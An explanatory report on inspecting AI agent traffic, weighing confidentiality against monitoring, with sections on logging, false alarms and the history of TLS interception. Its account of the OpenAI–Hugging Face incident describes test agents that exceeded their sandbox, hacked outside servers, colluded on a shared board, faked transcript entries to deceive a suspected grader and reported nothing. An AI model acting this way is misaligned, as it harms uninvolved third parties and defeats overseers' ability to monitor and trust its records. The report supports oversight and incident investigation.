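# Inspecting AI agent communications and protecting confidentiality

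## What is being inspected, and whose secrets does it hold?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and sending messages on someone's behalf. It is built around a large language model (LLM), as chatbots are. A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, whereas an agent opens files, searches the web, fills in spreadsheets and writes to people until it has finished the job. Agent traffic is everything the agent sends or receives, including prompts, the model's responses, tool calls, web requests and messages to other agents. Inspecting that traffic means reading it or running software over it, either live or afterwards. Employers, AI companies and public authorities all have reasons to inspect it, but it is full of confidential material, a good deal of it about people who don't know that an agent is involved.

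*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition from the programmer Simon Willison: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." As the paper describes the loop, the software around the model starts a list of messages with standing instructions and the user's request, and passes the list to the model. The model replies with a next step, often a request to use a tool. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the list and passes the longer list back to the model. This matters for confidentiality because if the agent opens a document at the second step, the software sends that document to the model again at every later step, unless something trims the list.

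As a result, agents send out much more data than users give them. *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G* (Bouazizi, 2026) analysed measurements from a study for 3GPP, the body that writes mobile-network standards. In 200 turns with a personal-assistant agent, the task given to the agent averaged 144 bytes, roughly a sentence or two, while the agent sent about 176,000 bytes to the internet per turn. Network overhead explains some of the gap, but the requests to the model also carried the accumulated context, the standing instructions and descriptions of every available tool, so anyone who inspects those requests sees far more than the user typed.

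### Five channels

The first channel runs between the user and the agent, and carries instructions, attachments and the finished answer. The second runs between the agent and the model, which a provider usually runs on its own servers. The second channel carries the most complete record of the work because the message list sent over it keeps growing.

A third channel connects the agent to tool servers, programs that let it do things like search a database or read a calendar. A common standard for this is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Its designers hold that a tool server should receive only the context it needs, and that the full conversation should stay with the application the user is running. This rule is sensible, but it covers only the conversation history. The model still writes each query, and it can include a paragraph of someone's medical notes if that looks useful. According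 to Model Context Protocol (2026), developers download its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, so there are many tool servers to trust. *Privacy Considerations with AI Tools*, a guide from the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), warns that such add-ons will probably have different privacy practices from the main product.

The agent also deals with websites, and how it was built affects what traffic this leaves on the local network. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, recorded the network traffic of several agents, including Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic. When Claude Code searched the web, it handed the search to the model's servers, so the local network carried little besides traffic to and from those servers. When it fetched a specific page, the address lookup and the download were both visible on the local network.

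Agents also send messages to other agents. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes the leading standard for these messages, Agent2Agent, which Google published in April 2025 and more than 150 organisations now support. The standard treats the receiving agent as opaque, so the agent that hands over work gets a description of it, a task number and progress reports, but no information about its tools, memory or model. The sending agent's owner cannot tell from the exchange where the material goes next.

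Checking only the final answer misses most leaks between agents. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that returned an appointment confirmation with no unnecessary private data, but sent the patient's complete medical record to a second agent. In 4,979 runs across five models, messages between agents contained private data that the task did not require in 68.8% of cases, compared with 27.2% for final answers. The models are old, from the GPT-4o generation, so these rates are poor estimates of how often current agents overshare. Whatever the current rate, a reviewer who read only the confirmation in the scheduling case would have missed the leak.

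### Where the traffic is readable

Most agent traffic crosses the internet under Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption behind the padlock in a web browser. Two computers begin with a handshake, in which the server proves its identity and both sides agree on secret keys. They then use the keys to encrypt everything they exchange. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), the current standard, specifies that only the two endpoints can see the data, even if an attacker controls the whole network between them. TLS does not hide how much data is sent, although the endpoints can add padding to obscure the amount. It also does not stop whoever runs an endpoint from reading the decrypted text, storing it, searching it or passing it on.

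That leaves four places where someone can read agent traffic without breaking any encryption.

| Place | What someone can read there | What stays out of view |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own machine | The whole message list, tool calls and results, local files and commands | What other companies do with the material after it arrives |
| A gateway, the server through which an organisation routes its agents' traffic | Model requests with all their accumulated context, plus any tool calls and web requests on the same route | Work on local files, and any traffic that goes round the gateway |
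| The provider | Every prompt and response for its model, and any web search it runs for the agent | Local activity and outside messages that never enter a prompt |
| The receiving service: a tool server, website or second agent | The query or message it receives | The rest of the conversation |

The agent's machine offers the widest view, but how much an inspector learns there depends on which record they read. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpy*, point out that an agent's own account of its work lists each action but not what happens within it. If the agent runs a small script that reads the user's login keys and uploads them, the account shows the command but not the file the script opened or the host it contacted. Their alternative is to record every program started, file opened and host contacted at the operating-system level. Some providers also encrypt the model's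 reasoning before returning it, so even the machine's owner can see only the agent's actions and not the reasoning behind them.

A gateway can read a request if it is one end of the TLS connection, or if it decrypts the traffic in passing, as companies have long done with their staff's web browsing. Since July 2026, MCP has put the name of the tool in a header, separate from the body of the message. A gateway can therefore block a forbidden tool, or count how often agents use a permitted one, without reading the body, where the medical notes would be.

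### Content, metadata and logs

The tool-name header is close to the line between content, which is what a message says, and metadata, which is who sent it, to whom, when and how large it was. TLS hides content far better than metadata, and metadata reveals more than one might expect. Li and colleagues tested 13 existing traffic-analysis methods using only the timing, direction, length and similar outward features of encrypted packets. They masked the addresses, which a real eavesdropper would also have. The best method correctly identified which of five kinds of work an agent was doing 73% of the time.

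Misuse was hard to detect from the same features. Seven of the 13 methods caught fewer than half of the malicious runs. All 13 were right more than 90% of the time, but 189 of the 209 test runs were harmless, so labeling every run harmless would also have been right 90% of the time.

Inspection can also be live or retrospective. A live check examines a message as it passes and may store nothing. A log is a stored record, either of the traffic itself or of what a monitor concluded about it, and people can use it months later to answer questions nobody had in mind when the message was sent. In either case, software can scan the message or a person can read it, and providers combine these options in various ways. By default OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, keeps abuse-monitoring logs for its business interface that may contain prompts, responses and the results of automated classifiers. Under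 zero data retention (ZDR), it promises not to store prompts and responses once a request is processed. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes live, automated safety systems that still evaluate each interaction under ZDR, one at a time, while staff have no access to the content for review.

OpenAI classes the classifiers' labels as metadata, which seems too lenient. Even a short label like "discusses a psychiatric diagnosis" is derived from a message's content and directly discloses some of it, unlike the message's size or time.

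Logs also get copied into other systems. For example, OpenAI lets enterprise customers feed logs from their ChatGPT workspaces into their own tools for legal searches and security monitoring. The same conversation can then be stored in the provider's systems and in several of the customer's, each with its own list of people who may open it.

### A duty owed to someone

Engineers call a channel confidential when no outsider can read it. Lawyers and doctors use "confidentiality" to mean a duty: someone who receives information in confidence owes it to a particular person to share that information only with the agreed people and use it only for the agreed purpose. Sending a client's secrets to a company that should never have had them breaches this duty, even over a flawless TLS connection.

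El Yagoubi and colleagues separate confidentiality, which here means keeping outsiders out, from data minimisation, which means limiting what even trusted insiders share with one another. Their count of leaks measures minimisation, so an unnecessary diagnosis in a message between two agents of the same hospital counts as a leak even if no outsider reads it. Whether it breaches a duty to the patient depends on what the hospital had agreed to.

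With a duty one has to ask who owes it to whom, and at least four parties have something at stake in an agent's traffic:

- The user, who gives the agent its instructions, may not want an employer reading every false start and private aside.
- The customer, the organisation that puts the agent to work (EU AI law calls it the deployer), wants to know what the agent is doing. It also has trade secrets to protect and promises of its own to keep.
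- The provider wants to catch people who misuse its model, and has secrets too, which is one plausible reason for encrypting the reasoning.
- The third party is a person whose information passes through an agent they do not use and did not choose. Third parties have usually agreed to nothing, and none of the other three has to ask them before switching on a log.

A contract can at least address the conflicting interests of the first three, but the third party has no say in its terms.

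### The law firm's agent

Suppose a solicitor asks her firm's agent to read an email from a client and draft a reply. The client has been in a road accident and has attached a medical report received from an insurer. The report is about a passenger in the other car, who is a stranger to the firm. The solicitor is the user and the firm is the customer.

The agent passes the instruction to the model, which returns a command to open the email. The agent opens it and sends the model the email and the report. The model then generates a query for a legal database, a tool server that another company runs, and includes the passenger's diagnosis in the query. The agent sends the results back to the model along with everything so far. The model next returns a command to consult a second agent, run by a firm that specialises in estimating compensation, and the first agent forwards the whole report with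 its question. The second agent sends the report to its own model, from a different provider, and returns a figure. The first agent gets a draft reply by sending its model that figure with everything so far, which is the third time that model's provider has received the medical report.

If each company keeps ordinary records, the copies look like this:

| | Copy | Holder | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
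| 1 | Session transcript on the agent's machine | Law firm | The email, the report, every query and answer |
| 2 | Gateway log | Law firm | The model requests, with the report in three of them |
| 3 | Abuse-monitoring log | Firm's AI provider | Prompts, responses and any classifier verdicts |
| 4 | Working data for the session | Firm's AI provider | The conversation so far |
| 5 | Query log | Database company | The diagnosis and the search terms |
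| 6 | Task history | Second agent's operator | The question, the full report, the estimate |
| 7 | Conversation context | Second agent's operator | The same material in a form its agent can reuse |
| 8 | Abuse-monitoring log | Second agent's AI provider | The report again |

Five organisations now hold eight copies between them, not counting the original email or anyone's backups. The case is invented, but most of the rows follow real products. According to Anthropic, Claude Code saves whatever passes through a tool to an unencrypted transcript on disk so that users can resume a session later. The provider's two copies match the two kinds of storage that OpenAI lists, though only some features create the second kind. Pydantic's *fasta2a*, a library for building agents that others can consult, stores the task history and the conversation context separately. The gateway log and the database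 company's query log depend on what each organisation chooses to record. The last row assumes that the second provider has defaults like OpenAI's.

All of these copies can be made without anyone being careless or malicious. The second agent's operator, for instance, has a good reason to store the task, because Ghumare notes that the Agent2Agent standard lets a client ask for it again hours later. He also warns against sending passwords along a chain of agents, because every agent in the chain can read them. Every agent could also read a medical report sent this way.

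The client and the passenger are both third parties, since neither uses the agent or chose it. But the client chose the firm, which owes her a lawyer's duty of confidence. She can ask what it does with her email and switch firms if she dislikes the answer. The passenger has no such relationship with the firm or the four companies behind it. Whatever rights the law gives her, she is unlikely to learn that the copies exist.

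The firm also has only a partial view. It controls the first two copies and has a contract that covers the next two. If it negotiates zero data retention with its provider, those next two should disappear, subject to the exceptions in the contract, leaving six. It can ask the database company about the fifth. For the last three, it depends on what the second agent's operator is willing to tell it, because the exchange between the agents doesn't show that a second provider was involved.

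## Why inspect agent traffic at all?

The law firm in the example can discover that its agent sent a stranger's medical report to another company only by looking at what the agent sent. Inspection can therefore protect confidentiality as well as breach it, and a customer that doesn't inspect its agent's messages, out of respect for privacy, may not know about its leaks. Providers also have reason to inspect traffic because some misuse of their models is not visible in any single message.

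### Misuse spread over many requests

A safety check that examines one exchange at a time works well when all of the harm is in that exchange, as with a plain request for help building a bomb. It can miss a user who spends an afternoon sending a model several hundred slightly reworded versions of a question it has refused. Any one version might pass for clumsy curiosity, and the likely search for a wording that works is visible only when the account's messages are examined together.

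An attacker can also split a job across sessions. In one session, the attacker asks for a program that lists the computers on a network, which any administrator might need. In another, the attacker asks for a polite email from an IT department to its staff. The model in each session has no information about the other session, and a check that keeps no data after an exchange ends can't connect the two requests.

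Misuse of stolen credentials is even harder to detect. Suppose a thief steals the key that an accounting firm's software uses to log in to the provider. The thief's requests arrive under the firm's name, and each one may look unremarkable. The sign of trouble is a change from the firm's past use, such as a new subject or ten times the usual volume at three in the morning. A provider can notice that change only if it has kept some record of past use. The customer is the victim here and would presumably be glad if the provider noticed.

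Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 describes an operation against about 50 organisations. Someone who read a single session from such a campaign would probably see only one or a few targets and not know how large the campaign was.

All this shows that a provider needs some memory, though not necessarily the stored text. Metadata is enough to count requests per account. To recognise several hundred versions of one question, the provider needs at least a fingerprint of the wording, and to recognise an attack split into parts, it probably needs the meaning. The argument for memory is strongest against zero data retention, under which OpenAI's automated checks examine each interaction separately. It has already led providers to write new retention rules.

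### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. There are two detailed accounts, a technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For the second, two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days on OpenAI's premises.

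In the test, ExploitGym, each agent received a piece of software with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It meant the agents to work alone and without open access to the internet. Many of the tasks were probably impossible by accident, since no model had ever solved 198 of the 898. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. While doing so, they found traces of one another in a software store that OpenAI ran so that agents could install packages, and they began leaving notes there.

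This had started well before July. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Around 26 May, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using the message board, along with cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious network scanning. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the store as a message board and as a route to other systems, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later, the agents' traffic took the store down, and OpenAI found that the agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store, which erased the old messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know of the message board or see why it mattered.

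Agents set up a new board the next day. Three hours after the first message there, 53 agents had posted 1,188. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They assigned one another work, set up mailboxes and vetoed one another's plans. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

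METR concludes that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to compute the hidden data for any task. METR understands that they could have submitted this data and passed. They held back because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and wrongly inferred that OpenAI was using a grader to check their transcripts for cheating, so they went looking for information about that grader.

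On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Over the next three days agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained access to its internal messaging platform. OpenAI lists several kinds of working access token for that platform but does not describe any messages that the agents searched or read. The access alone is serious because staff use chat to discuss customers, colleagues and unfixed security holes, and Hugging Face's employees had no part in OpenAI's test.

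Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its own data (Willison, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to investigate an attack by agents on its own systems, during which the agents had read 956 stored secrets. The files OpenAI recovered included Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI warned Hugging Face, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials, and OpenAI realised that its own agents might be the intruders.

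The incident is good evidence for inspection mainly because no agent reported it. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, none of which did. Yet the agents' written reasoning was often frank. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Software that read such reasoning would have had plenty to flag. OpenAI states that the monitoring it has since deployed would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, although an incident is easier to catch when one already knows what it looked like.

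But unusual network activity did trigger a warning on 27 June, and people looked into it and let the run continue. The alert of 19 July came from unusual account activity. Neither depended on anyone reading the agents' messages. OpenAI's problem in June was more bad judgement about what inspection had found than a lack of inspection. Hugging Face had a similar problem. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), an IT company's summary of Hugging Face's own reconstruction, reports that several security systems produced signals during the attack, but nobody put them together or gave them enough priority. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a serious signal now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

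The agents in this incident were OpenAI's own, running on OpenAI's own test with no user at the other end, so OpenAI could have read all of their reasoning before the break-in without violating a customer's confidentiality. The incident therefore makes a very strong case for AI companies to watch their research agents, but a weaker one for reading a law firm's traffic.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Anthropic and Meta both said in the weeks after the attack that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes further cases in which Claude models acted on real websites in ways nobody had intended, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact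 minimal. In one case, which Fortune and The Business Times also covered, a model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, and Anthropic took two months to detect and report it.

### What investigators need

After an accident, someone has to find out why it happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the possible causes into three types. System factors come from how developers built the model, such as its training data. Contextual factors come from the agent's surroundings, such as hostile instructions hidden in a web page. Cognitive factors are mistakes in handling the task, such as misunderstanding the request. The paper argues that investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools to tell these factors apart. Public incident reports rarely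 include an agent's reasoning, browsing history or similar details, because this information is sensitive.

The law firm's agent shows why the content matters. Suppose the passenger learns that her diagnosis reached a compensation firm, and complains. The agent may have misread the solicitor's request, followed an instruction planted in the client's email to forward attachments, or learned in training to send whole documents where an extract would do. In each case, the metadata would show one large message to one outside agent. To find the cause, an investigator would need the email, the prompt and, if possible, the model's reasoning, which would mean opening a log that contains the passenger's report.

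METR's investigation shows that attribution, timing and completeness matter in a log. Its team relied heavily on tracing each message on the board to the agent that wrote it and the agents that read it. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct those times and check them against 20 exact times from OpenAI. Most transcripts also had small gaps.

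Worse, some of the records were false. Because the agents expected a grader to read their transcripts, they developed ways to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. METR found such entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All the entries it found were small, obvious tests, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. A log is much better evidence if it is stored where the agent cannot reach it.

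Hugging Face's experience is the best argument for keeping logs instead of relying on live checks. The intruders had encoded much of what they took. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and investigators recovered the rest after reproducing the encoding key. A live check that stored nothing could not have read the encoded data and would have left investigators nothing to decode later.

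Investigators cannot answer every question from logs, even a complete set. METR's earlier list of questions for such investigations, summarised by The Decoder, includes whether the behaviour goes back to particular training runs and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. The investigation at OpenAI left both questions out of scope. A full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI also limited how much of the agents' raw reasoning METR could publish, to protect its intellectual property, which restricts what outsiders can learn.

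### Too much for people to read

The cryptographer Matthew Green has pointed out that there is too much of this material for people to read, so models have to do it. METR's six-day investigation, for example, involved over a thousand transcripts, often many millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the analysis, which cost roughly $400,000 in computing credits.

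The readers were not very good. One missed a large amount of data behind a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. When an intruder submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding label, the write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. The readers used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it lied. Still, the investigators judged that the work would have been completely infeasible in the time available without it.

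Hugging Face also used AI to reconstruct about 17,600 actions. The models it tried first were unsuitable because their safeguards treated analyzing an attack like launching one. According to noze, the company instead ran GLM 5.2, a model with freely downloadable weights, on its own computers. This helps keep an investigation confidential because the evidence need not go to another provider.

### The cost of false alarms

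Software that reads everything will make mistakes, and when harm is rare most of its alarms will be mistakes. Suppose a provider handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful. That makes 100 harmful exchanges. Suppose also that a filter catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. These figures are invented, and kind to the filter. It raises 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so the share of alarms that are true is

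90 ÷ (90 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%, or about 1 in 112.

Catching more of the real cases hardly helps, because a filter that caught all 100 would add ten true alarms and still raise the 10,000 false ones. Halving the false-alarm rate would remove 5,000 of them.

If the provider acts on alarms automatically, it interrupts about 111 innocent exchanges for each harmful one. Having people read every alarm first should prevent most of those errors, but it intrudes on privacy, because staff would open about 10,000 innocent exchanges a day, or more than three and a half million a year. At five minutes each, the work would take about 105 people working eight hours a day. The intrusion is worse with agents because a reviewer checking one odd database query may find an entire medical report in the accumulated context. Reviewers who see 111 false alarms for each true one may also start dismissing alarms without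 checking them carefully. In June, OpenAI's staff investigated a genuine alarm and still let the run continue.

A second filter changes the sum a good deal. It has to examine only the 10,090 flagged exchanges, so the provider can afford a slower and more capable model for the job. Suppose it keeps 90% of the true alarms and 2% of the false ones:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
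| All traffic | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| After the first filter | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| After the second filter | 81 | about 200 | 29% |

Three reviewers could now do the work of 105, but the number of missed cases would rise from 10 to 19 out of 100.

The 2% figure is the weak point, because the second filter has to clear exchanges that the first wrongly flagged, and the two are likely to make some of the same mistakes. For example, a consultant's authorized test of a client's network looks like an attack to both. If the second filter let through 30% of the false alarms instead of 2%, about 3,000 would remain, and under 3% of the exchanges still flagged would be flagged correctly.

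The provider could also wait for several alarms from the same account before a reviewer opens any conversations. Say the 10 million exchanges come from 500,000 accounts, 20 from each. If false alarms fell at random, fewer than one innocent account a day would set off three, while somebody trying hundreds of versions of a forbidden question would do so almost at once. The provider would have to keep a tally of alarms for each account, though not necessarily the text. A careful attacker who needs only one answer would never reach three. In practice, false alarms also cluster in particular accounts. A toxicologist may set off the same one all week, and would then be among the first people whose conversations a reviewer opened.

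## What did companies learn from decrypting web traffic at work?

As websites moved to encrypted connections, companies that had been scanning their staff's web traffic for viruses and leaked documents could no longer read it, so many bought equipment to decrypt it. This practice, called TLS inspection, has a much longer record than anything companies have tried on agents. In *A survey and analysis of TLS interception mechanisms and motivations*, de Carné de Carnavalet and van Oorschot (2020) identified 19 situations in which access to unencrypted web traffic still matters to someone. They also asked whether these uses justify decryption, or whether decryption is just the easiest way to carry on as before.

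### Two connections in place of one

A browser that opens a bank's website has to make sure that it has reached the bank. The bank's server sends a certificate, a file that ties the site's name to an encryption key and carries the signature of a certificate authority. Every device has a list of authorities it trusts, in the form of root certificates, and the browser rejects a certificate if it can't trace the signature to that list. An employer gets round this check by changing the list. It sets itself up as a certificate authority and installs its own root certificate on every work device. When an employee then visits her bank, this happens:

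1. The browser asks for a secure connection to the bank. The company's gateway catches the request and answers in the bank's place.
2. The gateway opens its own secure connection to the bank, and should check the bank's real certificate.
3. The gateway makes a new certificate in the bank's name, signs it with the employer's key and sends it to the browser.
4. The browser traces the signature to the employer's root certificate, accepts the forgery and shows the usual padlock.
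5. The employee types her password. The browser encrypts it for the gateway, which decrypts it, scans or records it, encrypts it again for the bank and sends it on.

The gateway now sits between two encrypted connections with different keys, and it holds everything sent over them as readable text. The employee could find this out by opening the certificate's details, which list her employer as the issuer instead of a public authority, but few people check.

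The browser never receives the bank's real certificate, so the gateway has to check it instead. If the gateway does this badly, the employee still sees a padlock.

### What happened to security

Durumeric, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception*, found a way for websites to recognise these gateways. A browser identifies itself in each request, for example as Firefox on Windows. During the TLS handshake it also lists the encryption methods and optional features it supports, and each family of browsers has a characteristic list. A gateway usually passes on the browser's name but performs the handshake with its own software, so the list doesn't match the named browser. For example, 82% of the intercepted connections offered a feature called Heartbeat, which none of the four main browsers had ever supported.

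The researchers applied this test to 7.75 billion handshakes, recorded in 2015 and 2016 at Mozilla's Firefox update servers, a group of shopping sites, and Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for many sites. They then compared the security of each intercepted connection with that of the connection the browser would have made by itself.

| Where | Connections intercepted | Of those, less secure | Of those, severely broken | Of those, more secure |
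|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox update servers | 4.0% | 65.7% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| Shopping sites | 6.2% | 26.5% | 17.7% | 4.1% |
| Cloudflare, US networks | 10.9% | 45.3% | 16.0% | 14.0% |

"Severely broken" means an attacker between the gateway and the website could decrypt the connection. The paper's introduction gives higher figures for connections made less secure (97%, 32% and 54%), but its breakdown by security grade adds up to the figures in the table.

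Earlier studies had found interception rates of only 0.2% and 0.4%. The new rates are rough because the test misses gateways that copy the browser's handshake and mistakes bots that pretend to be browsers for intercepted users. The estimate from Cloudflare's data was 31% before the researchers filtered out likely bots and kept only large US networks that mainly serve ordinary users.

Employers were responsible for only part of this interception. On the shopping sites, antivirus programs accounted for 58% of the interceptions that the researchers could trace to a product, and corporate gateways for 35%. But the gateways did more damage. Of the shopping-site connections that passed through a network gateway, 62% were less secure and 58% were severely broken, while under 1% improved. In the laboratory, 11 of 12 corporate products weakened connections in their default settings. The exception,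 made by Blue Coat, copied the browser's list of encryption methods.

*The Sorry State of TLS Security in Enterprise Interception Appliances* (Waked, Mannan and Youssef, 2018) tested 13 products and found elementary mistakes. Four did not check websites' certificates at all by default, so an attacker on the route could have impersonated any bank's website. Three came with the same signing key in every copy, so an attacker could extract the key from their own copy and use it to impersonate websites to the staff of any other company that had bought the product. Eleven accepted certificates signed using MD5, a method that cryptographers had broken years before. Most products also gave the browser an up-to-date connection when their own connection to the website was outdated, so the browser, the only software likely to warn about the problem, could not detect it.

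These rates can't fairly be applied to products on sale in 2026, because the tests are at least eight years old and the researchers told the manufacturers what they had found. But a gateway still does the checking for hundreds or thousands of people at once, and it holds a key that all their devices trust. In November 2019, the US National Security Agency (NSA) published advice on managing the risks of TLS inspection. CISA's *NSA Releases Cyber Advisory* (2019), a notice from the US government's cybersecurity agency, encouraged administrators to apply the advice and pointed them to CISA's own alert on the subject. Both agencies treated inspection as a security measure that brings its own dangers, and neither told companies to stop. The measurements support roughly the same view.

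### The dispute over TLS 1.3

Banks also decrypted traffic inside their data centres by sending a copy of it to a monitoring device that had a copy of the server's private key. The device could decrypt everything without relaying any connection, either immediately or from a recording made weeks earlier.

This worked because of how older versions of TLS could agree on keys. Under a method called RSA key exchange, the browser chose a secret and encrypted it with the server's public key. Anyone who had the matching private key could recover the secret, and with it the whole conversation. TLS 1.3 removed that option and requires a method called Diffie-Hellman, with fresh keys each time. In its simplest form, both sides know a number g and do their arithmetic modulo a large prime. The browser picks a random secret a and sends gᵃ, and the server picks a random secret b and sends gᵇ. Each side can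 then compute the same shared value:

(gᵇ)ᵃ = (gᵃ)ᵇ = gᵃᵇ

An eavesdropper sees gᵃ and gᵇ but can't feasibly compute gᵃᵇ from them. Both sides then delete a and b. The server's long-term key now only proves the server's identity, so a thief who steals that key next year can't decrypt this year's recordings. This property, called forward secrecy, also prevents the banks' monitoring devices from using the key to decrypt traffic.

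In September 2016 BITS, the technology policy division of a trade group for large US financial companies, wrote to the working group designing TLS 1.3. The group was part of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. BITS asked it to delay the standard until someone found a workable replacement for RSA key exchange. The banks needed decryption to detect intruders, stop leaks and trace failing transactions through many layers of equipment. The law also required them to keep the communications of brokers and certain other staff in readable form. One participant, Kenny (2016), said no: "We're trying to build a more secure internet." Kenny added that the group was on its fifteenth draft and had dropped RSA key exchange about a dozen drafts earlier.

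BITS had considered alternatives and found problems with each. Gateways in the middle of connections would add delay and more points of failure. Servers could export the fresh keys for each session, but a busy server has a huge number of sessions and nobody knows in advance which one will matter. Companies could record traffic at the endpoints, but they would have to keep recording software working on every machine, and a dishonest broker could tamper with the recorder on his own computer.

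In 2017 data-centre operators proposed a compromise. The server would use the same b for every connection and give a copy to the monitoring device, which could then take gᵃ from the recorded traffic and compute gᵃᵇ. The operators intended this only for traffic inside a data centre. IETF's *Strengthening Internet Security and Accommodating Data Center Requirements* (2017), a personal view and not an official position, was sympathetic to their needs. It also described other engineers' objection that no technical barrier would keep the method inside the data centre, so it could be used for wiretapping on the open internet.

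A revised proposal made decryption an explicit, opt-in feature. The working group considered it in London in March 2018. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported it there, but there was no consensus and the proposal failed. Ermert (2018), in *Better Cyber Security Problematic, Says US Financial Industry*, reports that Ted Hardie, who chaired the Internet Architecture Board, warned that governments might require operators to hand over the keys. BITS complained that the IETF was providing "privacy for crooks". Opponents argued that companies could still put gateways in the middle of connections. But TLS 1.3 hides more of the handshake, which makes it harder to pick out the traffic worth decrypting. Russ Housley, a former IETF chair who had presented the proposal and was advising the financial industry, said the change would cost millions.

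Housley also mentioned that the industry could try another standards body, and it went to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). *CYBER; Middlebox Security Protocol; Part 3* (ETSI, 2018) set out a variant called eTLS, or "enterprise TLS", in which the server reuses its key. Ordinary browsers can connect to such a server without changes. The server's certificate was supposed to carry a notice that eTLS was in use, but Popov (2018), in *ETSI releases standards for enterprise security and data centre management*, pointed out that the specification let operators omit the notice "in some essential circumstances". According to the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, a later version describes three arrangements, all of which use the variant only inside the enterprise and ordinary TLS 1.3 for any connection to the outside.

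In a statement by its two security directors, the IETF (2018) objected that reusing the key broke the assumptions behind TLS 1.3, and that the name would make people think they were getting TLS. ETSI changed the name to Enterprise Transport Security. EFF suggested that a company that controls its servers can record what it needs there, and can remove passwords before storing anything.

In *TLS 1.3 Operational Challenges*, Fenter (2020) still wanted enterprises to be able to decrypt a packet anywhere in their systems and follow a transaction all the way through, and still proposed ETSI's variant for this.

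The IETF's refusal looks right for a protocol on which billions of people depend. If it had built the banks' feature into the standard, every other operator would have had it too, and users would have had to trust all of them to use it only inside their own networks. The banks' strongest complaint was that replacing working equipment is expensive and that a bank that can't trace a fault may be offline for longer. Those burdens are real, but it is reasonable for the companies that want the monitoring to bear them. The refusal pushed inspection towards gateways and endpoints, where whoever does it at least has to control one of the machines.

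### What people accept, and the sites companies leave alone

*User Attitudes Toward the Inspection of Encrypted Traffic* (Ruoti, O'Neill and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 1,976 people, mostly in the United States, about the practice of decrypting traffic to inspect it. Participants were first given a short description of its protective and malicious uses. One of the researchers had earlier heard from a former student who worked in computer security and was angry to discover that his employer decrypted its employees' traffic.

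People objected more to secrecy than to inspection itself. In the 2014 survey, about 72% agreed that TLS inspection had acceptable uses, but 91% wanted their browser to tell them when it was happening, and 61% would think worse of a network's owner if they discovered it themselves. In 2015 the researchers asked about particular situations. Just under half of respondents would let an employer inspect traffic on a company computer without notice or consent, and most of the others wanted one or the other. When the employee used her own device at work, 32% rejected inspection outright.

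The respondents were online workers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and most said they had not known about TLS inspection before the survey. Their answers are decent evidence of what people consider fair once someone explains TLS inspection to them, but weaker evidence of how employees behave. The survey asked people only about their own traffic. It did not ask how they would feel if somebody else's employer read a message that contained their medical records, which is the passenger's position in the law firm example.

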